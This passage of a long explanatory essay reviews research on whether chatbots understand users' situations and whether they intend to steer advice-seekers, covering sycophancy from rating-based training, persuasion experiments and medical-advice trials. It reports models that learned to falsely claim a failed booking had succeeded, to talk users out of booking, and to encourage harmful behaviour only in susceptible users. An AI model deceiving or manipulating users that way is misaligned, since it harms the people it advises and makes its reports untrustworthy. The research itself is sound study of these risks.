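The study also shows that a model can fail a test of an ability it has. Models with only the first stage of training did no better than chance when asked outright where the object was, although their probabilities showed that many could track it. Further training to follow instructions raised OLMo 2's scores on the direct question by up to 52.4 points, while its scores on the probability test stayed level or fell slightly.

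The larger models' success shows less than it might seem to. Objects in these stories only move from place to place. No one is described removing a hat from a box that never had one, the kind of instruction that exposed the shortcut Tang and colleagues found, so a model using that shortcut might still get full marks. Also, only people had time limits. Drożdż and Heilbron themselves mention that much larger models have done worse than people at finding plot holes in longer stories. That task is closer to what an adviser has to do with the desk message, where the possible hole is that the manager may not know who reported him.

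### Who deceived whom

An earlier comparison with far more people found the opposite. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) gave 400 people and seven models short prompts such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", then asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. The models, which included GPT-4, Llama 2 and Google's Bard, are now roughly three years old. As a group they did no better than chance. GPT-4 did best, at 83 per cent, but 51 of the people made no mistakes. The models' answers also varied more than people's when the same question was asked three times.

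Some errors look very strange. The Autonomous University of Barcelona's *Your favorite virtual assistant responds to you* (2025) gives the example "Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck." Asked whether anyone read to Franck, one model replied that it was impossible to say for sure without more information, such as what John was reading.

Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, repeated the human part of the experiment with 120 people. Those who could reread the sentences while answering got 85.2 per cent right. Those who saw the question only after the sentences had disappeared got 73.0 per cent, which is lower than GPT-4's original score. In December 2025, OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5, which write out intermediate steps, scored higher than both groups.

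The original marking was also partly at fault. Rakshit and colleagues had another 350 people judge the seven models' 840 longer replies. In 191 cases, a large majority of these judges accepted a reply that Dentella and colleagues had marked as wrong, and in 54 cases they rejected one marked as right. Llama 2's replies had been right only about two-thirds of the time, but it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the incorrect one on every item. So that model had the ability but often didn't use it. This matters for the theory, but somebody who acted on a wrong reply would still have been misinformed.

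One disputed reply matters for advice. The model was given the prompt "Molly saw Mary hugging John and Molly was hugged by Mary" and asked whether Molly hugged John. It replied that there wasn't enough information to tell. Dentella and colleagues marked this as wrong because they wanted "No", but the prompt doesn't say whether Molly hugged John. Someone describing a quarrel would be better served by a chatbot that pointed out this kind of gap. The reply about Franck was a real mistake, since John did read to him. A useful test has to separate these two cases, or it will reward models for guessing.

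### Defining a concept and applying it

A chatbot can usually explain what retaliation at work is, but that doesn't mean it can recognise a case of it. When a person can explain a concept, we tend to infer that they can also recognise examples of it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why that inference works for people and may not work for models.

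Their example is the haiku, a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives 1 to every text it accepts as correct and 0 to every text it rejects. Call the right interpretation f*. Someone who believes that the middle line has eight syllables will define the haiku wrongly and write bad ones in the same predictable way, so a single question can expose the mistake. People misunderstand concepts in fairly few ways, and an examiner can therefore pick a small set of questions S, called a keystone, that nobody with a mistaken interpretation would answer correctly throughout. A model has potemkin understanding if

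f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

A model has Potemkin understanding of a concept when it passes an exam that would be good enough to test a person's understanding, but still has the concept wrong. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

The researchers asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. When the models then had to say whether an example fitted a concept they had defined correctly, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. (The paper reports this as 0.55, because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.) They failed 40 per cent of the time when producing an example, and 40 per cent when editing one. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB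 rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

The psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, which is close to what the desk writer's husband accuses her of. A chatbot that defines the sunk cost fallacy correctly but misidentifies it in posts could make the same mistake with gaslighting or retaliation. The user would have no warning, because the definition at the top of the reply would be correct.

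Whether these errors are unlike human ones, as the theory requires, is less clear. The paper's main results don't include a score for people on the same tasks, and plenty of students who can define a sunk cost would still disagree with an expert about whether a Reddit post describes one. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but a few examples can't show how often such mistakes occur. Newer reasoning models also did better on a separate test of whether models agreed with their own earlier examples. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 was still among the worst at editing examples, so consistency didn't guarantee that it could use the concepts.

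### What the people in the story believe

Theory-of-mind tests check whether a model can work out what a character believes. The classic stories are all over the internet, so researchers change a detail to make the familiar answer wrong. In one altered story from *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), a box of children's toys is labelled "nike shoes". The label would fool most people, but the character, Jake, wrote it himself. One model worked out that Jake could expect shoes only if he had forgotten, had memory problems, or someone else had written the label. The paper finds that reasoning models cope better with such changes and went completely wrong on only two of the modifications.

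*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports less encouraging results for reasoning. On HiToM, which tests whether models can track beliefs about other people's beliefs, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.75 against GPT-4o's 0.61, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.55 against 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering. Longer chains of reasoning tended to go with wrong answers, perhaps because they give a model more chances to abandon a correct first interpretation. None of these models is current, and the desk message needs only a simple version of the skill, which is working out what the husband thinks and whether the manager knows.

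### The same scene for a different user

Many chatbots now keep notes about their users between conversations. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether such notes change how a model reads somebody else's feelings. In one item, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The right answer is joy. In the paper's illustration, a model gives this answer when it has no notes, but with Kevin's situation unchanged, it chooses pride when the notes describe a privileged user and relief when they describe a disadvantaged one.

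The researchers took the 42 questions from an established test of emotional understanding and removed nine because reviewers thought the answers might reasonably vary with a person's background. They tested 15 models on the remaining questions. By their count, adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, and nearly all of those scores got worse.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
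|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 80% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 85% | 65% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% | 70% | 69% |

The first drop is hard to interpret because a profile adds irrelevant text, which may distract a model whatever it says about the user. The difference between the last two columns is smaller, but it is better evidence that the user's social position matters, since both columns involve a profile. Each of the 33 questions is worth about three percentage points, so on average Claude 3.7 Sonnet got less than one more question wrong for disadvantaged users, and DeepSeek-R1 got between one and two more wrong. Changes that cancel out don't affect accuracy, so Fang and colleagues also counted how often a model's answer differed from the one it gave with no profile. Answers changed more often for disadvantaged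 users.

This is similar to the test with the teenager's grandmother. A model that kept the user and the person in the story apart should give the same answer about Kevin whoever asks, but several of these models did not. Some of them wrote out reasoning in which the user's profile visibly influenced the judgement. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The fault seems at least partly fixable, because extra training on just 500 examples narrowed the gap between the answers given to the two kinds of user in two small models.

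### Facts the user leaves out

When users ask for advice about themselves, their circumstances should affect the answer, often considerably. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money that anyone might ask. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the client in the profile.

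For clients with few problems, the answers scored 5 to 6, the same as for a generic user or slightly better. For the most vulnerable clients, the scores for the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). This doesn't show that the chatbots misunderstood anything, since they had seen only the bare question. A human adviser who was given only that sentence and replied at once would have had the same trouble.

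In the second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. They chose the facts either by what ordinary users said they would be likely to mention or by what the professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. Neither method fully closed the gap. Either five facts were too few, or the models had the facts they needed but did not use them well enough. Nobody systematically checked o3's ratings against human experts' judgements, and a profile full of misfortunes might have led it to rate any advice as riskier. The direction of the result was the same for all three models, in both health and finance.

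An adviser can make up for an incomplete description by asking questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models do this with 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. But when given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5 per cent of their replies to ambiguous questions, and less often when the researchers supplied relevant passages from Wikipedia.

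Su and Cardie take this to mean that the models can recognize ambiguity but don't use that ability when they reply, and blame training that rewards answers more than questions. That seems plausible, but the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition may be a tendency to say yes. The prompt also told them to answer, which didn't encourage them to ask a question. All ten are older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

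Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, however. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined deep research agents, which search the web at length and write a report. When a request left out something important, every agent most often continued without detecting the gap. When an agent did detect it, it usually stated an assumption and continued. A stated assumption would be some help to the desk writer. If she read "I'm assuming your manager knows it was you", she could see which fact the advice depends on and correct it.

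*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains why the desk message is harder than the question about Annie. An ambiguous question has several readings, which a careful reader can find in the wording. An underspecified question is clear but leaves out information needed to answer it. "Should I resign on Friday?" is clear, but nothing in its wording points to the missing details about savings or the notice period.

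More questions aren't always better. *CLAIM* (2026) points out that needless ones interrupt people and annoy them, and proposes a way to decide when to ask. Several different models answer the same message, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the spread across the groups measures the uncertainty:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If five models all answer "wait", H is 0 and the chatbot can answer. If three answer "wait" and two answer "resign", H is about 0.97 and the chatbot should probably ask something first. The method has a weakness with personal advice. Five models could all answer "don't resign in anger" because that is the usual advice, even if the writer had not told them enough.

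Some descriptions are wrong as well as incomplete. A person may misremember the name of a diagnosis, for example, and asking for more detail may not reveal the mistake. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that one misleading phrase in a health prompt can lead a chatbot to give a confident but entirely wrong answer.

### Long conversations

Most of these tests use a single message, but people who are upset tend to keep writing. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes another problem with fixed sets of test messages, which is that good scores mean little once developers train models on them. Both problems are reasons to test models in whole conversations that nobody has written in advance.

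Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*), tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations. A language model played a user with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or an insecure attachment style) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with something risky. It played each of the 30 combinations three times with each chatbot, for up to ten turns. Another model scored every reply from 1 (nothing concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

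The scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply with the users who simulated mania and psychosis. The researchers attribute this to ordinary supportive behaviour, which can reinforce a user's particular vulnerability. Agreeing with someone's feelings is usually kind, but a person who sees hidden threats everywhere may take it as confirmation. In a long version of the desk conversation, the chatbot might fairly say "that sounds suspicious" at the second turn. It would be a bad sign if it was still saying so at the eighth, after the writer had mentioned the cleaner, the lift and a wrong number.

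Part of the rise may come from the design. The simulated user tried to provoke a bad reply, and the conversation stopped when it judged that it had succeeded, so many conversations were bound to end badly. The design can't explain everything, because simulated users with the same aims but no vulnerability drew significantly less concerning replies, and the chatbots differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, barely above the minimum, and the next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. An Anthropic model had also played the user and scored the replies, but when an OpenAI model did both, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest score, at 1.9. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. All nine models are now about a year old or more.

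The automated scoring is only moderately reliable. Its ratings correlated at 0.49 with those of 27 clinicians, but when two clinicians rated the same reply, their ratings correlated at only 0.41. Clinicians who treat these conditions often disagree about whether a reply is harmful.

A chatbot that scores badly here may have lost track of the situation, or it may have followed every detail of the user's account and still gone along with it. In the second case, it had the ability to follow the situation but did not use it for the user's benefit. The scores do not show which of these two explanations for failure applies.

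Weilnhammer and colleagues also tried to change how the conversations went. In each conversation, they replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a calmer one and let the same chatbot carry on from there. For comparison, they ran a second copy from the same point with the original reply left in. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the calmer reply than after the original, and the difference persisted over five further turns without fading significantly. The difference was small, averaging about 0.4 on the ten-point scale, and in most cases it can't have been enough to turn a harmful exchange into a good one.

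## Whether a chatbot chooses to steer the person it advises

A chatbot that keeps agreeing with a suspicious user may leave them more suspicious, whether or not it has understood their story. People often defend the chatbot by saying it doesn't choose to have this effect. That claim could mean several things, some easier to defend than others.

Suppose the writer of the desk message gets this reply:

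> You did the right thing and he punished you for it. You don't owe these people another week. Friday could be your first real decision in months.

She resigns. Any of the following might be true:

1. The reply influenced her, and without it she would have stayed.
2. Training had rewarded replies for their effects on people, such as a thumbs-up, and this made encouraging replies more likely.
3. The model represented her as hurt and undecided and predicted how she would react to different words, and the prediction affected what it wrote.
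4. The model had the goal that she resign, weighed different ways to bring that about, and wrote the reply as part of a plan.

Only the last is choosing to steer in the full sense, and the others can occur without it. A horoscope could lead someone to resign, though its writer had never heard of her. A doctor with bad news can predict that a patient will cry, and choose gentler words, without intending to cause the tears. Someone can also try to persuade a friend and fail, so intending to influence a person doesn't guarantee that it happens.

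### What would count as an intention

In his main book on the subject, published in 1987, the philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans. Someone who intends to resign on Friday treats the matter as settled. She works out the means, such as drafting a letter, and rules out whatever would conflict, such as agreeing to run a meeting on Monday. She reconsiders only if she has a reason to. To intend her resignation in this sense, a chatbot would have to settle on that result, look for ways to reach it, and keep working towards it when she raised an obstacle. If she wrote "But I have no savings" and it immediately told her to wait, it can't have been very committed to her leaving.

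Daniel Dennett required much less for a system to have beliefs and desires. For Dennett, it has them if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably enough. Someone taking this stance assumes that a thing is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. People do this when they say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. The prediction still depends on attributing the right desire. If the same chatbot also encouraged people to stay when they were inclined to, "it wants her to resign" would predict badly, while "it wants her to feel supported" might predict both replies well.

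A more exact proposal comes from Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, who define intention through the reasons for an action. An agent that took action a intended to cause outcome o if

guaranteeing that another action a′ would also cause o makes a′ just as good for the agent

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have started the fire even if something else were going to destroy it. A fuller version of the definition covers people with several reasons, none of them sufficient alone, such as a donor who wants to help, look good and pay less tax.

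It is hard to examine what a language model treats as good, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that uses only behaviour. The tester guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. In one trial, a user who might be having a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help, and that goal came from OpenAI's training. In another trial, the researchers supplied the goal by instructing GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana. It kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple instead.

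The behavioural test is easy to pass. A thermostat passes because it stops heating when something else keeps the room warm. A table of medical advice could pass if it had separate entries for callers with and without an ambulance on the way. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems. They prove that it agrees with their stricter definition if the system would do what is best for its goals under every such change in circumstances, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They say it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

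The test can also give odd results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The user's claim may instead have made GPT-4 recognise the explosive, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

Even so, the test helps separate what training rewarded from what a system pursues. In the video game CoinRun, an agent collects a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the usual training levels. When researchers put the coin in front of an agent trained on these levels, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. Training had rewarded getting the coin, but the agent's goal, if it had one, was to reach the end of the level. An agent trained on levels with the coin in many different places did go for the coin.

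A chatbot whose training rewarded approval might likewise have learned to seek approval, or only to write the kind of sentence that usually gets it. A tester could tell the chatbot that the desk writer will give any answer the top rating. If it still urged her on, it would not be doing so to win approval, though the rewards for approval in training might explain how it got the habit.

### How ratings produce flattery

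Sycophancy can develop through a series of ordinary steps:

1. The model writes many replies to messages like the one about the desk. By chance, some are more encouraging than others.
2. People rate the replies. The encouraging ones get slightly more approval, because agreement is pleasant and nobody rating a reply on Tuesday knows what will happen after Friday.
3. An update makes the approved replies more likely, along with features they share, such as praise.
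4. The updated model writes the next batch, which is more encouraging on average, and the process repeats.

A small preference can have a large effect. In a common form of this training, a penalty keeps the new model close to the old one. The ideal result for a reply y is then

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose 30 per cent of the old model's replies encourage the writer to resign and 70 per cent urge caution. The encouraging replies earn an average reward of 0.7, the cautious ones earn 0.6, and β is 0.05. The difference in reward multiplies the odds of encouragement by e², or about 7.4, so they go from 3 to 7 to about 22 to 7. The new model encourages her 76 per cent of the time.

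Nobody in this example wanted more people to resign. The raters liked feeling supported, the company wanted replies that people liked, and the update to the model was just arithmetic. It is less clear how much of the sycophancy in real chatbots arises this way, since models could also learn flattery from the text they are first trained on.

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update fits these steps. In its first note, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI also ignored concerns that expert testers had reported about the model's behaviour. Even so, the company may not have intended the model to flatter users.

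### Learning whom to encourage

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far this process could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ratings and began another.

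Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful ways to win approval. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. In one task, it had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to discourage the user from going by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

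In the therapy-style conversations, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. These users approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour, while the others approved of sound advice. Background notes suggested that susceptible users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise nearly everyone else properly. It also learned to do this when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible and the two groups differed in some other way.

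A simple training process could produce this behavior, even though it looks like a swindler choosing a victim. If encouragement earns approval only when certain cues are present, training will strengthen encouragement after those cues. The model needs at least a crude representation of the user to tell the two kinds of user apart, but it doesn't have to predict how its encouragement will affect anyone.

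The search for a better method can also happen during training. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about the tickets but learned to talk users out of booking. This change happened over many rounds of training, as updates strengthened whatever still earned approval. A travel agent who switched tactics this way would seem determined to avoid bad reviews, but the model didn't have to compare the two tactics in any one conversation.

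Some evidence suggests that a chatbot can choose to steer the person it advises. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write private notes before replying, some of the notes described manipulating the user, usually for the user's supposed benefit, which resembles planning. But in its notes the model tended to justify whatever training had rewarded, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. Other studies have found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, so Williams and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion about intent.

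The researchers set the goal in these experiments by deciding what the simulated users would reward. They admit that some of these users were unrealistic, and no real people took part. The largest model they trained had 27 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the results are better evidence about this kind of training than about current chatbots. The results do suggest a particular risk in training on user ratings. When users rate replies, the model may have a good deal of information about the person judging it, and could adapt to that person's weaknesses. It usually has no information about paid raters, so it can't adapt to them in this way.

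Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Their scores were the same as before training when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

### A part without an actor

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot has no literal beliefs or intentions and that its behaviour is role-play "all the way down". A language model continues text, so if the text begins by describing a helpful assistant, the model writes what such a character would probably write. The character can change as the conversation goes on. A long exchange about a spiteful manager may start to read like a story about a wronged employee and her loyal friend, and loyal friends in stories often tell the employee to walk out.

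They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of an object" has normally chosen one. A chatbot may not have chosen any object and may only be giving answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. The desk writer could try a similar test by regenerating the advice. If the chatbot urges her to resign in one reply and to be patient in the next, it probably had no settled plan for her.

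But Shanahan and colleagues also mention that a chatbot could easily record its object in a hidden monologue, and many current chatbots write hidden steps before they reply. Their paper is mainly about models that have had only the first stage of training. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how later training affects the comparison with role-play, and that the distinction between the model and the characters it plays may start to break down. A model that has learned to play one supportive adviser in almost every conversation is less like an improvising actor than the comparison suggests.

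Goldstein and Levinstein reach a less sceptical conclusion in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026). They ask whether chatbots have beliefs, desires and intentions, which they think requires both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of representations, much of it from studies like the one on Othello-GPT.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether chatbots act is "genuinely open". Producing text can count as acting, since people do much of their work that way. Programs that use language models to write software can break a job into parts, follow a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. A follower of Dennett would naturally describe this in terms of beliefs and goals. However, users set the goals, many sessions start from scratch, and a program's behaviour may reflect a mix of training, hidden instructions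 and user requests with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is that a slight change of wording can produce very different behaviour.

The objection that a chatbot's goal comes from someone else is one of the weaker ones, since a charity canvasser also gets the goal from an employer and still intends to raise the money. The objection that each conversation starts from nothing is weaker now that many chatbots keep notes between conversations. Instability is a stronger objection. If the chatbot urges the desk writer to resign after one version of her message and to stay after another with the same meaning, neither outcome seems to be its goal.

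Goldstein and Levinstein offer two answers to the problem of instability. One is that each conversation involves a new agent with its own goals. The other is that the varied replies may serve a constant underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, even if what the model says differs from what it believes. If the second is right, a sycophantic chatbot would be much more like a person who flatters on purpose. But a chatbot that merely had a habit of agreeing would produce many of the same replies. Ward and colleagues' test could help distinguish deliberate flattery from a habit of agreeing by checking whether the flattery stops when approval is certain.

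### Planning ahead and persuading people

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives evidence that a language model can plan, which people sometimes doubt because it writes one token at a time. The researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, as it wrote rhyming poetry. Before the model began a line, it represented words that might rhyme at the end, and these words shaped the rest of the line. In one couplet, it represented "rabbit" as a rhyme for "grab it". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

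So a model can choose an ending and then choose words that lead to it, which is one part of what Bratman meant by a plan. A reply to the desk writer might begin with praise because the model had already represented "resign" as the ending. But in the poem, the model planned only the text, and the person who asked for it supplied the goal of rhyming. Choosing words to fit a rhyme doesn't require predicting how the reader will feel or what she will do.

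Other research has measured how well models can persuade real people when someone gives the models a goal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and several recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In three of the experiments, each person rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again.

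The models moved people's ratings by 8.2 points more than members of the public did, by 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and by 4.6 more than elite debaters, some of them world champions. Many of the debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still did worse than it did.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it said. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent.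 People were also poor at noticing when their partner's claims were false.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, talking about the charity with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking about it with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

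In all four experiments, the researchers told the models what to argue for and which general strategy to use. The results therefore show what models can do when instructed to persuade, but they don't estimate how often chatbots push people without being told to. They also suggest that a model can strongly influence someone without a subtle understanding of that person. A reply giving the desk writer thirty reasons to leave might sway her by sheer number, even if several were wrong.

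Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months, when Hackenburg and colleagues offered people a new bonus. This is reassuring about opinions that people can revise, but less so about decisions they can't take back, because the desk writer would still have lost her job if she resigned on Friday and changed her mind by spring.

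### Direction without intention

We can still reasonably say that an ordinary chatbot doesn't choose to steer people, if choosing means forming its own aim for a particular person, committing to it and planning how to achieve it. None of these experiments shows a chatbot doing that. In each one, people supplied the goal through a prompt, a request or a reward. Whether a chatbot has intentions in some weaker sense depends on which account of intention we use. A model instructed to make someone say "banana" passes Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, and Dennett's stance would predict its behaviour well. Shanahan and colleagues would say that it plays a character with that goal.

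The claim is false if it means that a chatbot can't work towards a goal or treat people differently according to their weaknesses. Even a chatbot with no aim can give advice that leans one way, just as a loaded die lands on one side more often than the others. Training can make encouragement more likely than caution for reasons unrelated to whether a particular person should resign.

This kind of bias can matter more than one friend's bad judgement because it affects many people in the same way, whereas different friends make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about resigning. If an update raises the share of replies that encourage resignation from 30 to 35 per cent, 5,000 more people will be encouraged to resign, and none of them can see the pattern from their own conversation.

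Researchers can look for the pattern without settling what an intention is. They could send a chatbot the desk message many times, sometimes adding "I'm inclined to go" and sometimes "I'm inclined to stay". If it usually told people to do what they were already inclined to, its advice would depend on their inclinations instead of the facts about the office.

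## Experiments with people who took chatbot advice

A chatbot's tendency to encourage or caution people matters only if they act on what it tells them. Several experiments have tested this by giving people a chatbot, or a reply from one, and recording what they decided, felt or later did. These experiments don't measure understanding directly. Even if a chatbot represents a situation well, people can end up worse off because they tell it too little or ignore the useful part of its reply. A chatbot can also help without representing the situation at all, by repeating standard advice that happens to fit. But some of the experiments show whether a failure began with the model, with what the user told it, or with what the user did with the reply.

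### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a trial run from Oxford. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in Britain short written scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one, the symptoms pointed to a bleed around the brain. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right step for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions without seeing the intended answers.

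The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now at least two years old.

The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly, with no participant in between.

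| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking with a participant | Chose the right step, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot did much worse than the models had done alone. Whichever model they used, fewer than 34.5 per cent of their answers named a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, so if about a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47 per cent of the control group's were. When choosing what to do, chatbot users were right less than 44.2 per cent of the time, and the control group did no worse. Guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. Both groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

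When people ask for advice about their own lives, usually nobody can compare what they typed with what was really happening. In this experiment the researchers could, because the written scenario stood in for the actual situation and the participant's messages were the description of it. The models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when given the scenario, but only about 69 per cent of the time when given the messages. The share fell again, to about a third, in the participants' final answers, so correct answers were lost both when participants described the scenario and when they used the chatbot's replies.

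To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the information needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. One reply focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. Two people sent very similar descriptions of the bleed around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. The rewording test for the desk message is meant to detect this kind of reversal.

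The second loss of accuracy came from how participants used the replies. The chatbot suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and about a third of them were right. Participants then listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39 per cent were right, so they did hardly better than by picking at random from its suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed pretty confident.

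A doctor would ask about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter. Models of this generation seldom asked for missing information, as Su and Cardie found with ambiguous questions.

OpenAI responded to the trial by saying that the model tested is outdated. That is true, and a current chatbot may well ask better questions and explain itself more clearly. But GPT-4o alone had already named a relevant condition in 94.7 per cent of cases, so more medical knowledge could have raised that figure only slightly. Most of the improvement in naming conditions would have to come from the conversation. A better model could help more with choosing what to do, which GPT-4o alone got right less than two-thirds of the time.

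Only another trial with real people could show such an improvement. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on medical exam questions matched to a scenario, while the people using it scored below 20 per cent on the scenario itself. Simulated conversations also predicted real people's results poorly. When GPT-4o played the patients, it named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and its scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to those of the real participants.

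The participants weren't ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details about the patient's life, and someone with a real headache doesn't have to pick out that symptom from a written description. On the other hand, a person in pain may be too frightened to describe it well.

### Advice that people followed

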